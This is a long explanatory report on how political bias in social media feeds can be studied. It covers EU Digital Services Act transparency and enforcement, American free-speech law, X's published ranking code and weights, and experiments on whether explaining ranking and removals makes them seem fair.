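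The database is also badly incomplete for some platforms. This table gives two counts, which should match, of the restrictions each platform imposed on its own initiative under its own terms in the second half of 2025. The first count comes from the platform's transparency report and the second from its statements in the database.

| | Transparency report | Database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
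| Instagram | 55.9 million | 53.1 million |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
| YouTube (without advertisements) | 30.0 million | 0.2 million |
| X | 20.9 million | none |

X submitted about 220,000 statements in those six months, all about illegal content and almost all about synthetic media such as deepfakes. It sent nothing on 52 days, and half of its statements arrived more than a month after the decision. Demotions under its rules on hateful conduct or elections would be among the missing 20.9 million, so the database can't be used to study the decisions that X's users argue about most. Trujillo and colleagues can't tell whether X failed to notify the users or notified them and didn't send copies to the database. Since X's transparency report was much more complete, they suspect that separate teams handle the report and the database submissions.

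Even the field on automation is unreliable. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) noted that Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no statements as fully automated, and Trujillo and colleagues found the same a year later. An auditor who suspects a classifier of political bias therefore can't separate its decisions from those of human moderators on these platforms.

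Tessa and colleagues used the database to check whether platforms restricted content differently around the European Parliament elections of June 2024. In their risk reports, the platforms claimed to have taken special measures for the elections, such as dedicated teams and closer monitoring. The researchers found no meaningful change in the number, speed or type of restrictions around the vote. The platforms may have done less than they claimed, or they may have acted in ways that don't generate statements. The vague categories could also have hidden a real change.

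One spike that did look political came on 11 September 2024, when LinkedIn restricted an unusual number of comments and labelled them election misinformation. The comments dated from mid-July, so the researchers connect them with the European elections. But a gunman also shot at Donald Trump in mid-July, so the comments could have been about the American election instead. The label made the spike visible, but it can't show which election the comments were about or which side they supported.

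### Ranking rules, risk reports and a second feed

Most of the dispute about feeds concerns ranking rather than penalties, and the DSA also covers ranking directly. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems and why some matter more than others. A platform whose ranking depended heavily on authors' politics would have to disclose this or break the law.

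The article doesn't require platforms to disclose the numerical weights, though. A statement like "we consider what you like and reply to" is true whether a reply counts the same as a like or ten times as much, and that difference can determine which party's posts rank higher. Written descriptions can also be confusing. For example, X's help page is hard to reconcile with the weights in its code.

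Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act require platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their systems pose to elections, public debate and freedom of expression, among other things, and to take steps to reduce them. Article 36 allows the Commission to demand extra measures in a crisis. Article 37 requires the platforms to pay for a yearly audit by an outside firm.

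A good risk assessment could reveal more about political bias than any outside study. A company could repeat Twitter's 2020 experiment and publish how much its ranking amplifies each party in every EU country. But the company chooses what to measure, and it may remove confidential material from the public version. The auditor checks whether the company has met its legal duties, but the law doesn't define a politically neutral feed, so the auditor has no baseline for judging whether a feed is neutral.

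Article 38 is probably the most useful of these provisions for outside researchers. It requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, meaning that it ignores what the platform has inferred about the user. Gauthier and colleagues needed a second feed for their experiment on X, and every very large platform that recommends content in the EU must now offer one.

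The feed used for comparison may not be chronological. TikTok's non-personalised feed shows videos that are popular locally and around the world. If one party's videos are more popular, they will fill both that feed and For You, and comparing the two will show little amplification even though both favour that party. Researchers could still use the comparison to learn what personalisation adds for different kinds of user.

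### What researchers can get

Article 40 gives researchers access to two kinds of data. Since 2023 they have had the right to ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts and view counts. For private data they need approval from a national regulator, usually Ireland's, because X, Meta, TikTok and Google all have their European headquarters there. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) reports that the Commission adopted the detailed rules for private data in July 2025 and that its application portal opened that October.

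The companies' private data could settle questions that no one outside them has been able to answer. A breakdown of where the views came from would help a great deal in explaining the jump in views of Elon Musk's posts in July 2024, and the ranking scores of a sample of his posts from before and after the jump would help even more. Researchers could also apply the equal-penalty test if they had the labels on left-wing and right-wing accounts and the posts that led to them. The research has to concern risks in the EU, so a team could study how X treats German parties but would struggle to justify a study of Republicans and Democrats.

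Little is publicly known yet about what researchers have obtained from the portal. The 2026 studies of political skew on X and TikTok relied on test accounts, volunteers and public counts. Most of those teams had collected their data before the portal opened, so its absence from their work doesn't mean it has failed. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) predicted that the first requests would go slowly because researchers, regulators, universities' data protection officers and platforms would use different language and have different expectations. Applicants must also pass independent vetting, disclose their funding and explain how they will handle the data.

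*Puppets or partners?* points out that applicants must say precisely what data they need in order to show that their request is necessary and proportionate. But outsiders often don't know what a company records. The new rules should help by requiring platforms to publish inventories of their data, though they don't settle which categories the inventories must include.

*Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes unexplained rejections of requests for public data, delays of weeks or months, and research data that differ from what ordinary users see. Each platform also decides which kinds of account and which older posts to include, which could distort a political comparison even if nobody intended it. If a platform supplied data only from large accounts, a party with a few famous politicians would be well represented, while a party that relied on thousands of ordinary supporters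 would seem to have hardly any reach.

### Enforcement since 2025

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. The Commission considered X's blue badge, which anyone can buy, misleading. It also objected to X's archive of advertisements and to the obstacles X had put in researchers' way. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that X had 60 working days to say what it would do about the badge and 90 to remedy the other two problems. None of the three grounds concerned political bias, the missing statements of reasons or X's refusal to remove posts, although the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, had described the expected fine as a punishment for not censoring people.

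In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its obligations on advertisements and research data. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will screen researchers' applications faster, provide public data for free, and stop forbidding eligible researchers to collect it automatically from the site. This could allow something like the shadowban audits that became difficult after X restricted academic access in 2023. The national regulators' joint board thought the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in how X would have it audited. The Commission clarified several points and accepted the plan anyway. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry it out, and an outside audit will follow.

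The European Commission has been investigating X separately since December 2023, in a case that does concern ranking. In January 2026 it announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it was widening the inquiry. EUbusiness reports that the Commission is now examining whether X has properly assessed and reduced all the systemic risks of its recommender systems, including those from its switch to one based on Grok.

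It doesn't seem to have produced a finding on ranking. On 6 November 2026, the Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok's For You feed. Officials called it the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender, according to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*. The finding concerns repeated exposure to videos about sadness, isolation and body image, not politics (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). A separate investigation into TikTok and elections was still open early in 2026 (eucrim, *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*).

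The risk duties have some force. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission used Meta's own risk reports against it in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*. The danger from scam advertisements had remained largely unchanged over four annual reports, and the Commission thinks Meta did too little about it. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. A political case would be harder to make, because everyone agrees that there should be as few scams as possible, but people disagree about how much of a feed should come from the AfD or the Greens.

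### What American law allows

Americans have no general legal right to a politically neutral feed. Texas and Florida tried to create something like one in 2021, and the Supreme Court considered both laws in *Moody v. NetChoice* in July 2024. It sent the cases back without finally upholding or striking down either law, because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws might cover, including direct messages and online marketplaces as well as feeds.

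But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a company running a feed like Facebook's is expressing itself when it chooses and orders other people's posts by its own standards. Under the First Amendment, a state may not interfere with that merely to achieve what it considers a better balance of views. A law requiring such feeds to treat all viewpoints equally would therefore probably fail, whichever party it helped.

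The majority did not decide how to treat an algorithm that responds only to users' behaviour. X's feed could be classified either way, because its network learns from users' behaviour but people at X set the scoring weights.

Both state laws also required platforms to explain individual removals to the affected users, much as Article 17 does. Appeals courts had disagreed about whether this was constitutional, and the Supreme Court told them to ask whether the duty would unduly burden the platforms' expression. The test comes from a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, and it allows the government to make businesses disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what they offer.

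Two months later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court considered a California law that required large platforms to disclose more than plain facts. They had to tell the state's attorney general whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and several other categories, and how they moderated each one. The court held that this requirement probably compelled X to give its opinion on controversial subjects, and blocked it. In February 2025 California agreed not to enforce that part of the law. Platforms must still file their terms of service, so X's descriptions of "restricted reach" are available from the attorney general.

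In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, opened an inquiry into "tech censorship" and asked the public for examples of platforms denying or degrading service because of people's opinions or affiliations. The replies can show what users complain about, but complaints alone can't show whether platforms suppress political posts.

The FTC could get better evidence by demanding internal documents, and it might not need a neutrality law to act on them. X denies limiting content because of anyone's views. If its records showed otherwise, the FTC could argue that X had deceived its customers. Punishing X for a false promise should be easier to defend in court than punishing it for an unbalanced feed, though a company could avoid this risk by promising less.

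### The free-speech objection

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has argued that forcing platforms to justify their moderation interferes with their editorial freedom. A newspaper that had to explain every rejected letter to a state official would soon start considering what the official wanted to hear, and might print some letters just to avoid the paperwork. A platform that rejects millions of posts has a stronger incentive to do the same.

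Governments of either party can misuse such demands. California's law required platforms to report on the kinds of speech that many Democrats wanted them to remove. Under a Republican chairman, the FTC demanded documents from Media Matters, a liberal group that had published criticism of X. A federal judge blocked that demand in August 2025 as probable retaliation. The European Commission also has a stake, since some of the politicians whose reach it might examine want to reduce the EU's powers.

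Supporters of mandatory disclosure reply that a duty to report a decision leaves the company free to make it. They also question the comparison with a newspaper, because readers can see everything a newspaper has printed and judge its slant, while users of X each see a different feed and can't see anyone else's. If companies alone decide what to reveal, nobody outside can check their claims to be neutral.

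How convincing this argument is depends on what the law requires. If a company has to define extremism, it must take a position on a disputed question, and officials can then press it to take another. Reporting how many people saw a post in For You requires only a number. Officials could use that number to apply pressure too, but so could journalists and rival parties, and the company could use it to defend itself. Giving vetted researchers access compels even less speech, because the company doesn't have to publish anything.

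The court in *X Corp. v. Bonta* suggested that a state could perhaps impose a milder duty, requiring a platform to publish a sample of the posts it had removed but not to explain the removals. Readers could then judge the politics of those posts, which no transparency report lets them do. To detect the biased platform in the table, they would also need a sample of the rule-breaking posts it had left up.

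## What published ranking code reveals and leaves out

Neither the DSA nor American law requires a platform to publish the code that ranks its posts. X published some of its code in 2023 and several times in 2026, and is the only major social network to have published any part of its ranking code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Code can reveal things that a test account can't. If a platform multiplied one party's scores by 0.8, that number would have to appear in its code or settings. But a post's rank also depends on a trained neural network, the data used to train it, and settings that X can change at any time, and X has published much less of these.

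### The 2023 release

On 31 March 2023 Twitter put parts of its recommendation system on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Elon Musk hoped volunteers would improve it. Fortune (2023) reported that he also presented the release as a way for people who suspected shadowbanning to find out the truth.

The scoring weights attracted the most attention. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found them in an explanatory file, according to CSMaP, New York University's centre for research on social media and politics. In that file, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered counted as much as 75. But *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an independent guide to the code, lists a reply at only 13.5 points. The two figures probably come from different versions of the file. Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute,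 noticed that Twitter had already changed it once since the release. The table also lists the weights that Antipov found in the code X published in August 2026.

| | 31 March 2023 | Revised, April 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 27 | 13.5 | 5 |
| Likes equal to one reply | 54 | 27 | 10 |

The number 27 causes confusion because a reply was worth 27 retweets in the first version and 27 likes in the second.

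These weights can decide which side ranks higher. Take the two invented posts from the discussion of bias, a left-wing one with a 12% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, and a right-wing one with 8% and 4%. Counting only likes and replies, the right-wing post wins by 1.12 to 0.60 under the first set of weights, by 0.58 to 0.33 under the second, and by 0.24 to 0.16 under the third. Its lead shrinks from 87% to 50%, but it comes first every time. (The result would favour the left if left-wing posts were the ones that drew more replies.)

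Readers of the 2023 code also found four labels that recorded whether an author was Elon Musk, a "power user", a Democrat or a Republican. Twitter's engineers said they used the labels only to measure how changes to the system affected each group. Musk said he hadn't known about them and that they shouldn't be there, and Twitter removed them from the public code the same day.

X's earlier published code labelled posts by Musk, Republicans and Democrats. The system used these labels to count how often it showed each group's posts, and the published code didn't use them to raise or lower a score. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, describes that code as revealing a preference for Musk's posts and measurements that favoured Republicans over Democrats, which is more than the labels show.

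Counting can still influence a ranking. If engineers cancel any change that costs Musk views, his posts are protected even though no line of code favours them. This is plausible, since *Platformer* had reported only weeks earlier that engineers had boosted his posts because he was unhappy with his numbers. The party labels are easier to defend, because a company would need a count of this sort to avoid a partisan skew. Removing them made the code look more neutral, but if Twitter also stopped counting internally, it became less able to notice a skew.

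Another rule in the code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by four when ranking them for the author's followers and by two for everyone else. The rule doesn't mention politics, but if right-leaning users were more willing to pay Musk for a subscription, the rule would have increased the right's exposure.

CSMaP noted that Twitter had left out important parameters, some ranking inputs, the trained model and the data. Narayanan added that the weights would be useful only as long as Twitter kept the file up to date. In January 2026, Social Media Today wrote that X had never updated the code as promised. This is slightly overstated, since the weights did change once, but the public version had fallen years behind.

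### January to July 2026

On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish, within seven days, all the code that decides which posts and advertisements X recommends. He said X would repeat this every four weeks, with notes explaining what had changed. PPC Land (2026) reports that the code appeared on 20 January, three days late.

By then X had replaced its ranking system with one based on Grok. In the old system, from 2023, engineers chose a long list of facts about each post and user for the software to use. The new network works mostly from the record of what the user has liked, answered and shared. Both systems use a neural network's predictions, which the old one multiplied by its weights. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, therefore exaggerated the difference when he told Engadget that the old version scored posts by their actual numbers of likes and replies,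 while the new one scored them by predictions. But more of the decision now takes place inside the network, where people can't read it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thinks this means even X's own engineers can't understand it.

X's January release included the scoring formula but withheld the weights "for security reasons", so nobody could tell whether a reply counted the same as a like or 54 times as much. In that respect it revealed less than the 2023 release. Thickstun called it "redacted" and complained that it gave the false impression that outsiders could use it for an audit.

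Many users drew conclusions from the release anyway. Folk theories about the algorithm had existed for years, but the people spreading them could now claim to have read the code. One post, with more than 350,000 views, advised people that X would reward conversation, and another warned that changing topics would hurt their reach. Thickstun said the release couldn't support such advice.

The next update in X's notes is dated 15 May, 115 days after the January release. Under Musk's schedule, X should have published four by then. The May update included a small two-layer demonstration model, with about 3 gigabytes of files, so that anyone could run the process from finding candidate posts to ranking them. X also published parts of Grox, a service that sorts posts into categories and looks for spam and violations of X's rules. The notes included the scoring formula but still not the weights.

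In July Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase once staff had checked it for security holes. He also said he would invite outside reviewers to confirm that the running system matched the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Hutchinson (2026) noted in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* that X's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

### The weights return

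X's release of 13 August 2026 was 10 to 15 times larger than the previous version, though it still didn't include the entire codebase. It restored the scoring weights and added the code that limits posts' visibility and the code that trains the ranking network. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch interview in which Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said outsiders could run some of the systems themselves. Coleman also said X would consider improvements submitted by the public. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, X said it wanted people to be able to judge whether the system was fair and understand why they saw particular posts.

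The release fully answered one of the complaints about the January version and included details that matter to political users. According to Antipov, comments in the code explain that a negative reaction affects ranking only if the person came across the post in their home feed. If 500 activists open an opponent's post from a link shared in a group chat and report it, their reports shouldn't lower its rank.

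The code also shows how a label affects a post. For example, a label named "for emergency use only" puts a post behind a warning and keeps it out of the home feed. But the code can't show which posts received this label or what counted as an emergency.

The August release also raised doubts about how complete the earlier ones had been. In May, X had described Phoenix as its way of finding out-of-network posts. Antipov found that the August code also used SimClusters, an older system that groups accounts into communities based on whom they follow. X may have brought SimClusters back over the summer, or it may have used the system all along and left it out of the description. Such communities often divide along political lines, so a researcher trying to explain why liberals get conservative posts would want to know which explanation is right.

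Antipov and others who have read the code describe dozens of labels and weights but mention none that names a party. If X runs the code it published, this is some evidence against a crude rule, such as a penalty on every Republican's posts.

### What has changed since August

X has updated the code often since August. The X user Peter Mick reads each release with the help of the AI model Claude. His *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* lists changes to one weight in late September, mid-October, early November and early December 2026. X missed its four-week schedule in the first half of the year but seems to have roughly kept to it since the autumn.

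| | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |
| Likes equal to one "not interested" | 86.4 | 78.7 |
| Likes equal to one report | 468 | 331 |

Mick says "not interested" now counts more heavily against a post, which is true compared with the week before. But since August, X has raised the weight of a like by 42% and the weight of "not interested" by only 29%, so a predicted "not interested" now cancels out fewer predicted likes than it did then. Only the ratios between the weights affect the order of posts, so if X doubled every weight and changed nothing else, the feed would stay the same.

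Frequent changes to the formula complicate audits. An audit that recorded feeds from September to November would have covered at least three versions. But the public code now gives approximate dates for the changes, so researchers could check whether the balance between parties shifted when a weight changed. The teams who audited X around the 2024 and 2025 elections had no such dates.

In the December release, X's software also marks posts that seem to push people to reply, and according to X, a marked post gets no points for predicted replies. If the invented right-wing post were marked, its score under the August weights would fall from 0.24 to 0.04, well below the left-wing post's 0.16. Which post ranks higher would then depend on whether the software treats a provocative question about immigration as a plea for replies. Mick thinks the rule is already in force but can't be sure, because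 the last switch that controls it isn't in the public code.

Mick also found a rule that X had written but not turned on. It would cut the score of an out-of-network post by 70% if the post had more than 7 reposts for every 100 likes, or unusually many clicks on its link. X calls this "negativity". Campaigners repost to spread the word, so the rule could lower the scores of political posts from both sides, and would have the largest effect on whichever side reposts more.

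### What the missing parts prevent

X still hasn't published the model parameters of the network it uses every day, which is the most important omission. Programmers often call these parameters "weights" too, but they are different from the scoring weights X has published. X's scoring weights count a predicted reply ten times as much as a predicted like, while the parameters determine which posts the network expects a particular person to reply to.

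An auditor who had both, along with some volunteers' histories, could compare the network's predictions for Democratic and Republican politicians' posts, then recalculate the volunteers' feeds with a lower weight for replies and see which party gained. Anyone can do this with the demonstration model, but the results would apply only to that model. X says in its documentation that the real one is larger, but not by how much. Lazzaroni complained that the January release gave researchers the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs, and they still don't have the model behind the real feed.

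The training data is missing too. Mohsen Foroughifar, who teaches business technologies at Carnegie Mellon University, told Engadget that a model trained on biased data may be biased whatever else the company does. X's network learned from people's reactions to posts that earlier versions of the system had chosen to show them. Many left-wing users have left the site since 2022. If most of the remaining reactions come from the right, the network may have become worse at recognising posts that left-wing users would like. With the data, researchers could check whether its predictions are less accurate for one side. Without it, they can't separate what users want now from what the network absorbed from a lopsided past. (X has a good reason not to publish the data, which is a record of what millions of people read, liked and reported.)

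Leibniz-HBI argues that preferences for right-wing extremist content are no longer visible in the code but are now built into the model, because populist and right-wing politicians provoke more reactions. This could be right, and it fits some of the experiments on real users, but the published code doesn't show it. Confirming it would require the same unpublished parts that X would need to release to prove itself neutral.

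X has also withheld the instructions for its detector of coordinated reply spam. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026) describes how the detector works. A language model reads a thread of replies and picks out posts that look like coordinated spam. Ordinary code then discards the result if the model picked only one post or didn't pick the newest reply, and it exempts any account that the thread's author has already answered. If the detection passes these checks, X sets the reply's ranking score to zero and attaches a label that can limit its visibility.

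The published code includes all these checks but not the prompts, which are the language model's written instructions on what to look for. According to a note in the code, X left them out to make the system harder to game, and a spammer could indeed use them to practice getting past the checks.

The prompts matter because political campaigning can look like spam. Fifty accounts that reply to a senator with the same slogan may belong to fifty volunteers or to one person. If a prompt's examples of spam all came from one movement, the model might flag that movement's replies more often. With the prompts and the language model the platform uses, outsiders could test this by submitting the same threads with the parties' names swapped and counting how many replies the model flagged in each version. This matched-post test wouldn't require anyone's private data.

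### Exemptions from the spam detector

Onyx Digital Intelligence lists several exemptions from X's detector, along with their names in the code. The detector skips replies in threads started by an account with fewer than 1,000 followers, replies from accounts with a high internal reputation score, and accounts with a grey badge, which X gives to governments, officials and international organisations.

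The evidence for these exemptions is uneven. Mick also found that X's reply-spam labels skip big accounts, which supports the exemption for reputation, though Mick may be describing different labels. Only Onyx Digital Intelligence's reading supports the exemption for governments. The exemption is also incomplete if Onyx Digital is right that an exempt account's reply can still get a score of zero.

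If the exemption works as described, it favours people in office over their challengers. A minister's press office could paste the same reply under fifty posts without getting a label, while a challenger's volunteers could not. No party benefits permanently, because the badge goes with the office. Members of the opposition may hold one too, so the exemption may favour politicians with an official position over those without one. X could argue that wrongly hiding a government's flood warning would be worse than letting some official spam through.

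Because of the follower threshold, if someone with 600 followers posted about abortion and received dozens of coordinated hostile replies, this detector would not check them. X's name for the rule, "low blast radius", suggests that the company considers the harm too limited to be worth the effort.

### One user's report

Published ranking code describes general rules, so X pairs it with "Under the Hood", a report on an individual user's labels. During the pilot, X offered the report to some accounts at least a year old that had posted at least ten times in the previous month. Roboin Blog published one of these reports in full.

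The report covered 383 posts from July 2026, two of which X had hidden from recommendations to non-followers as possible spam. The file lists one post label, "SPAM_HIGH_RECALL", and no account labels.

The author could therefore rule out an account-wide label for July, at least among the labels the report covers. People who complain of shadowbanning often have this kind of label in mind. If the account's reach had halved in July, two restricted posts out of 383 would be very unlikely to explain the drop.

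But the report doesn't identify which two of the 383 posts were labelled, which leaves 73,153 possible pairs. If 40 of the posts were about politics and X's detector made its mistakes at random, the chance that both labelled posts were political would be about 1%, so it would be suspicious if both were. It would not be suspicious if both were advertisements for a giveaway. Readers can't tell from the report whether either was the case. Roboin Blog suspects that X left out the details to prevent abuse, since a spammer could use them to learn which posts get past the detector.

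The reports could reveal more about bias if people pooled them. Suppose 1,000 left-wing and 1,000 right-wing users each shared a report covering 300 posts. If X had labelled 0.5% of one side's posts and 0.75% of the other's, the totals would be 1,500 and 2,250, a gap far too large to be luck. The gap still wouldn't show bias, because one side might have posted more spam, and nobody could check that without knowing which posts were labelled.

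Researchers could get around this by running accounts that each post about only one party, so they would know the politics of any labeled post. To be comparable, the accounts for the two parties would have to post nearly identical messages, and the platform could easily mistake them for spam.

### What Meta, TikTok and YouTube publish

The other large platforms describe their ranking mainly in words. Since 2023 Meta has published "system cards" for parts of Facebook and Instagram, which explain the steps in ranking and list many of the signals and predictions involved. It also lists the kinds of post that Facebook demotes. TikTok says its feed depends on signals such as likes, shares, searches and whether people finish a video, and it can tell users in general terms why a particular video appeared. YouTube names clicks, watch time, survey answers, likes and dislikes among its signals. In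 2016 Google engineers published a technical paper on how YouTube's recommendations worked at the time.

None of these descriptions includes the current scoring weights. The public knows about Facebook's weights mainly from documents that former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021. They showed that Facebook had once given emoji reactions, including the angry one, five times the weight of a like, and that by 2020 it had cut the angry reaction's weight to zero. Also in 2021, the *New York Times* described a leaked TikTok document containing a formula much like X's. The formula multiplied predicted likes, comments and watch time by weights and added the results, but the document didn't establish what those weights were.

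Musk can fairly claim that X is well ahead of its competitors in publishing ranking code. For some questions about politics, though, an announcement is more useful than code. In February 2024 Meta said that Instagram and Threads would stop recommending political posts from accounts people didn't follow, unless they chose to receive them. In January 2025 it said it would begin recommending such posts again. The 2024 announcement gave a likely explanation to any campaigner whose posts reached fewer strangers that spring. But Meta did not publish the classifier that decided which posts were political, so outsiders couldn't check whether it flagged posts about abortion rights as often as posts about the right to life.

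## Experiments on whether explanations make ranking seem fairer

Companies explain their ranking systems partly in the hope that users will then find them fair. Research on procedural justice gives them some reason for that hope, because it finds that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when the process seems fair. Much of the evidence comes from courts and the police. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) mentions the ruling in *Bush v. Gore*, which settled the 2000 American presidential election. People complied quickly, and the Supreme Court's standing did not measurably suffer.

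A process usually seems fair when people can put their own case (voice), the decision-maker applies the same rules to everyone (neutrality) and treats people with courtesy (respect), and people believe the decision-maker means well (trustworthy motives). Tom Tyler, a professor of law and psychology, did much of the research behind this list. But as Pan and colleagues point out, Tyler also found that many people judge a decision's legitimacy largely by whether it gives them what they wanted.

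### A lower grade than expected

Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) reports a nonpolitical experiment that grew out of an incident in a university class. Students discovered that some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. They calmed down when the instructor promised a statistical correction, but got upset again when they saw the original and corrected grades side by side.

Kizilcec recreated this with 103 people in an online course who graded one another's essays. Software combined the grades each essay received and adjusted them for harsh or careless graders. Participants were randomly assigned to three groups. The first saw only the final grade. The second also read that a statistical procedure had corrected for graders' bias and accuracy. The third got the same explanation, along with the individual grades and the adjustments to them.

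The learners then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. In this table, learners count as disappointed if they had graded their own essay more than 2 points above the grade they received.

| What learners saw | Learners | Trust, disappointed | Trust, not disappointed |
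|---|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 39 | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and explanation | 34 | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, explanation and individual grades | 30 | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Without an explanation, disappointed learners trusted the system much less than the others, by about one standard deviation. The explanation removed the gap, but the extra detail brought it back. Kizilcec suggests that the detail may have confused people, who said they understood the system less well, or drawn their attention from the procedure back to the bad grade.

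The explanation looks less impressive on a closer reading of the table. About 40% of the change in the gap came from learners who weren't disappointed, whose trust was lower with the explanation, though with about 17 people per cell on average, that drop could easily be chance. The trust score also includes understanding, so an explanation could raise it without making the grade seem fairer. The explanation described the procedure but also included the claim that the procedure corrected for bias, which learners had no way to check.

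If feeds work the same way, a short statement that X ranks posts by predicted interest might reassure people more than a table of scoring weights. But the result may not apply to feeds, because these learners had probably not spent years hearing that the graders were biased against people like them.

### Explaining Facebook's feed

*Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency* (Rader, Cotter and Cho, 2018) reports an online experiment on different ways of explaining Facebook's News Feed. Some explanations described how the system reaches its results, and others gave only the reasons for having it. Rader and colleagues found that every explanation made people more aware of how the feed works and helped them judge whether it was biased and whether they could control it. The explanations were less helpful for judging whether the feed's output was correct, or whether the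 system behaved sensibly and consistently.

A good explanation that helps someone judge whether a feed is biased might convince them that it's biased rather than fair. The weaker result for consistency matters more in a political dispute, because a user who suspects that Facebook treats one party's posts differently wants to know whether it ranks similar posts alike, and they can't learn that from a general description of the system.

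Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, showed 40 Facebook users which of their friends' posts the feed had left out. Nearly half (19) were dissatisfied or angry when they saw what was missing. Yet 21 came to appreciate the algorithm during the session, often because the hidden posts were things like birthday messages between other people. When participants could move any of a mixture of shown and hidden posts from one group to the other, they moved only 17% on average.

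Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 participants answered a follow-up question. Of these, 24 said the study had left them equally or more satisfied with the feed, and 6 said it had left them less satisfied. Even if all ten who didn't reply had become less satisfied, the majority would still be 24 to 16. But the study had no comparison group and combines the "same" and "more" answers, so it doesn't show that disclosure raised satisfaction.

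Kizilcec's disappointed learners seem to have lost trust when they received detailed information about their own case, but such information did little lasting harm to these Facebook users' trust. The most likely reason is that the Facebook users found they had missed little they cared about. If the missing posts had come mainly from one party's supporters, the same tool would have given the users evidence for a complaint.

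More recent work doesn't settle whether explanations make ranking seem fairer. *The Effects of Explainability and User Control on Algorithmic Transparency* describes an experiment with 240 people on an invented short-video platform. How transparent and legitimate the platform seemed depended on a combination of three things: whether it explained its recommendations, whether users could control them, and how much participants already knew about algorithms. Instagram and LinkedIn now tell users why they are seeing some recommended posts. In *Exploring social media users’ experiences with algorithmic transparency cues*, Oeldorf-Hirsch, Romann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 515 American users about such messages. A survey can show what people notice and how they feel about it, but not whether the messages changed how fair they think the feed is.

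### Reasons for removing a post

On Reddit, volunteer moderators run each community and often remove posts without telling the author. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 users a few hours after moderators removed their posts. Of these users, 24% agreed that the removal was fair and 60% disagreed.

About 40% said they had received an explanation, and these people were more likely to consider the removal fair. The link was fairly strong, with a standardised regression coefficient of 0.384, where 0 would mean no association. Among people who got an explanation, those who learned something new from it were more likely to consider the removal fair (0.200). Whether a person or a bot seemed to have written the explanation made no significant difference.

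This was a survey, not an experiment, so the explanations may not have caused the difference. Moderators who take the trouble to explain removals may also make better decisions, and removals may be easier to explain when the post plainly broke a rule. Only 8.2% of the people the researchers contacted filled in the survey, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

People who had read the community's rules before posting were less likely to think the removal of their post was fair (regression coefficient −0.314). The paper's abstract states the opposite, but its regression table and discussion clearly support this result. Several respondents had read the rules, believed they had followed them, and were baffled or furious when a moderator removed their post anyway. Publishing rules may therefore add to some users' sense of injustice by giving them a standard to hold moderators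 to.

In the written answers, some users whose political posts had disappeared without notice decided that the moderators were biased, and one wrote of being punished for disagreeing with the moderators' opinions. This is consistent with how people form folk theories when they have no other information. But the survey can't show whether a notice would have changed these users' minds.

There is even less evidence on demotion, and most of it concerns behaviour. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, in which hiding offensive posts didn't change users' behaviour. The paper also describes an earlier study of Facebook comments, in which removal made commenters less likely to post similar comments and filtering had no significant effect. Facebook told commenters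 when it removed their comments, so the difference could be due to the notice, the removal or both.

Users' behaviour is also a poor guide to whether they think a platform is fair. *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) reports that, in a University of Florida study of Reddit, removals reduced later rule violations. A user who becomes more careful after a removal may accept the decision, or may resent it and fear another. Someone who stops posting about immigration because they think the platform punishes their views would look equally well behaved in the data.

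### Who decides, and whether people like the decision

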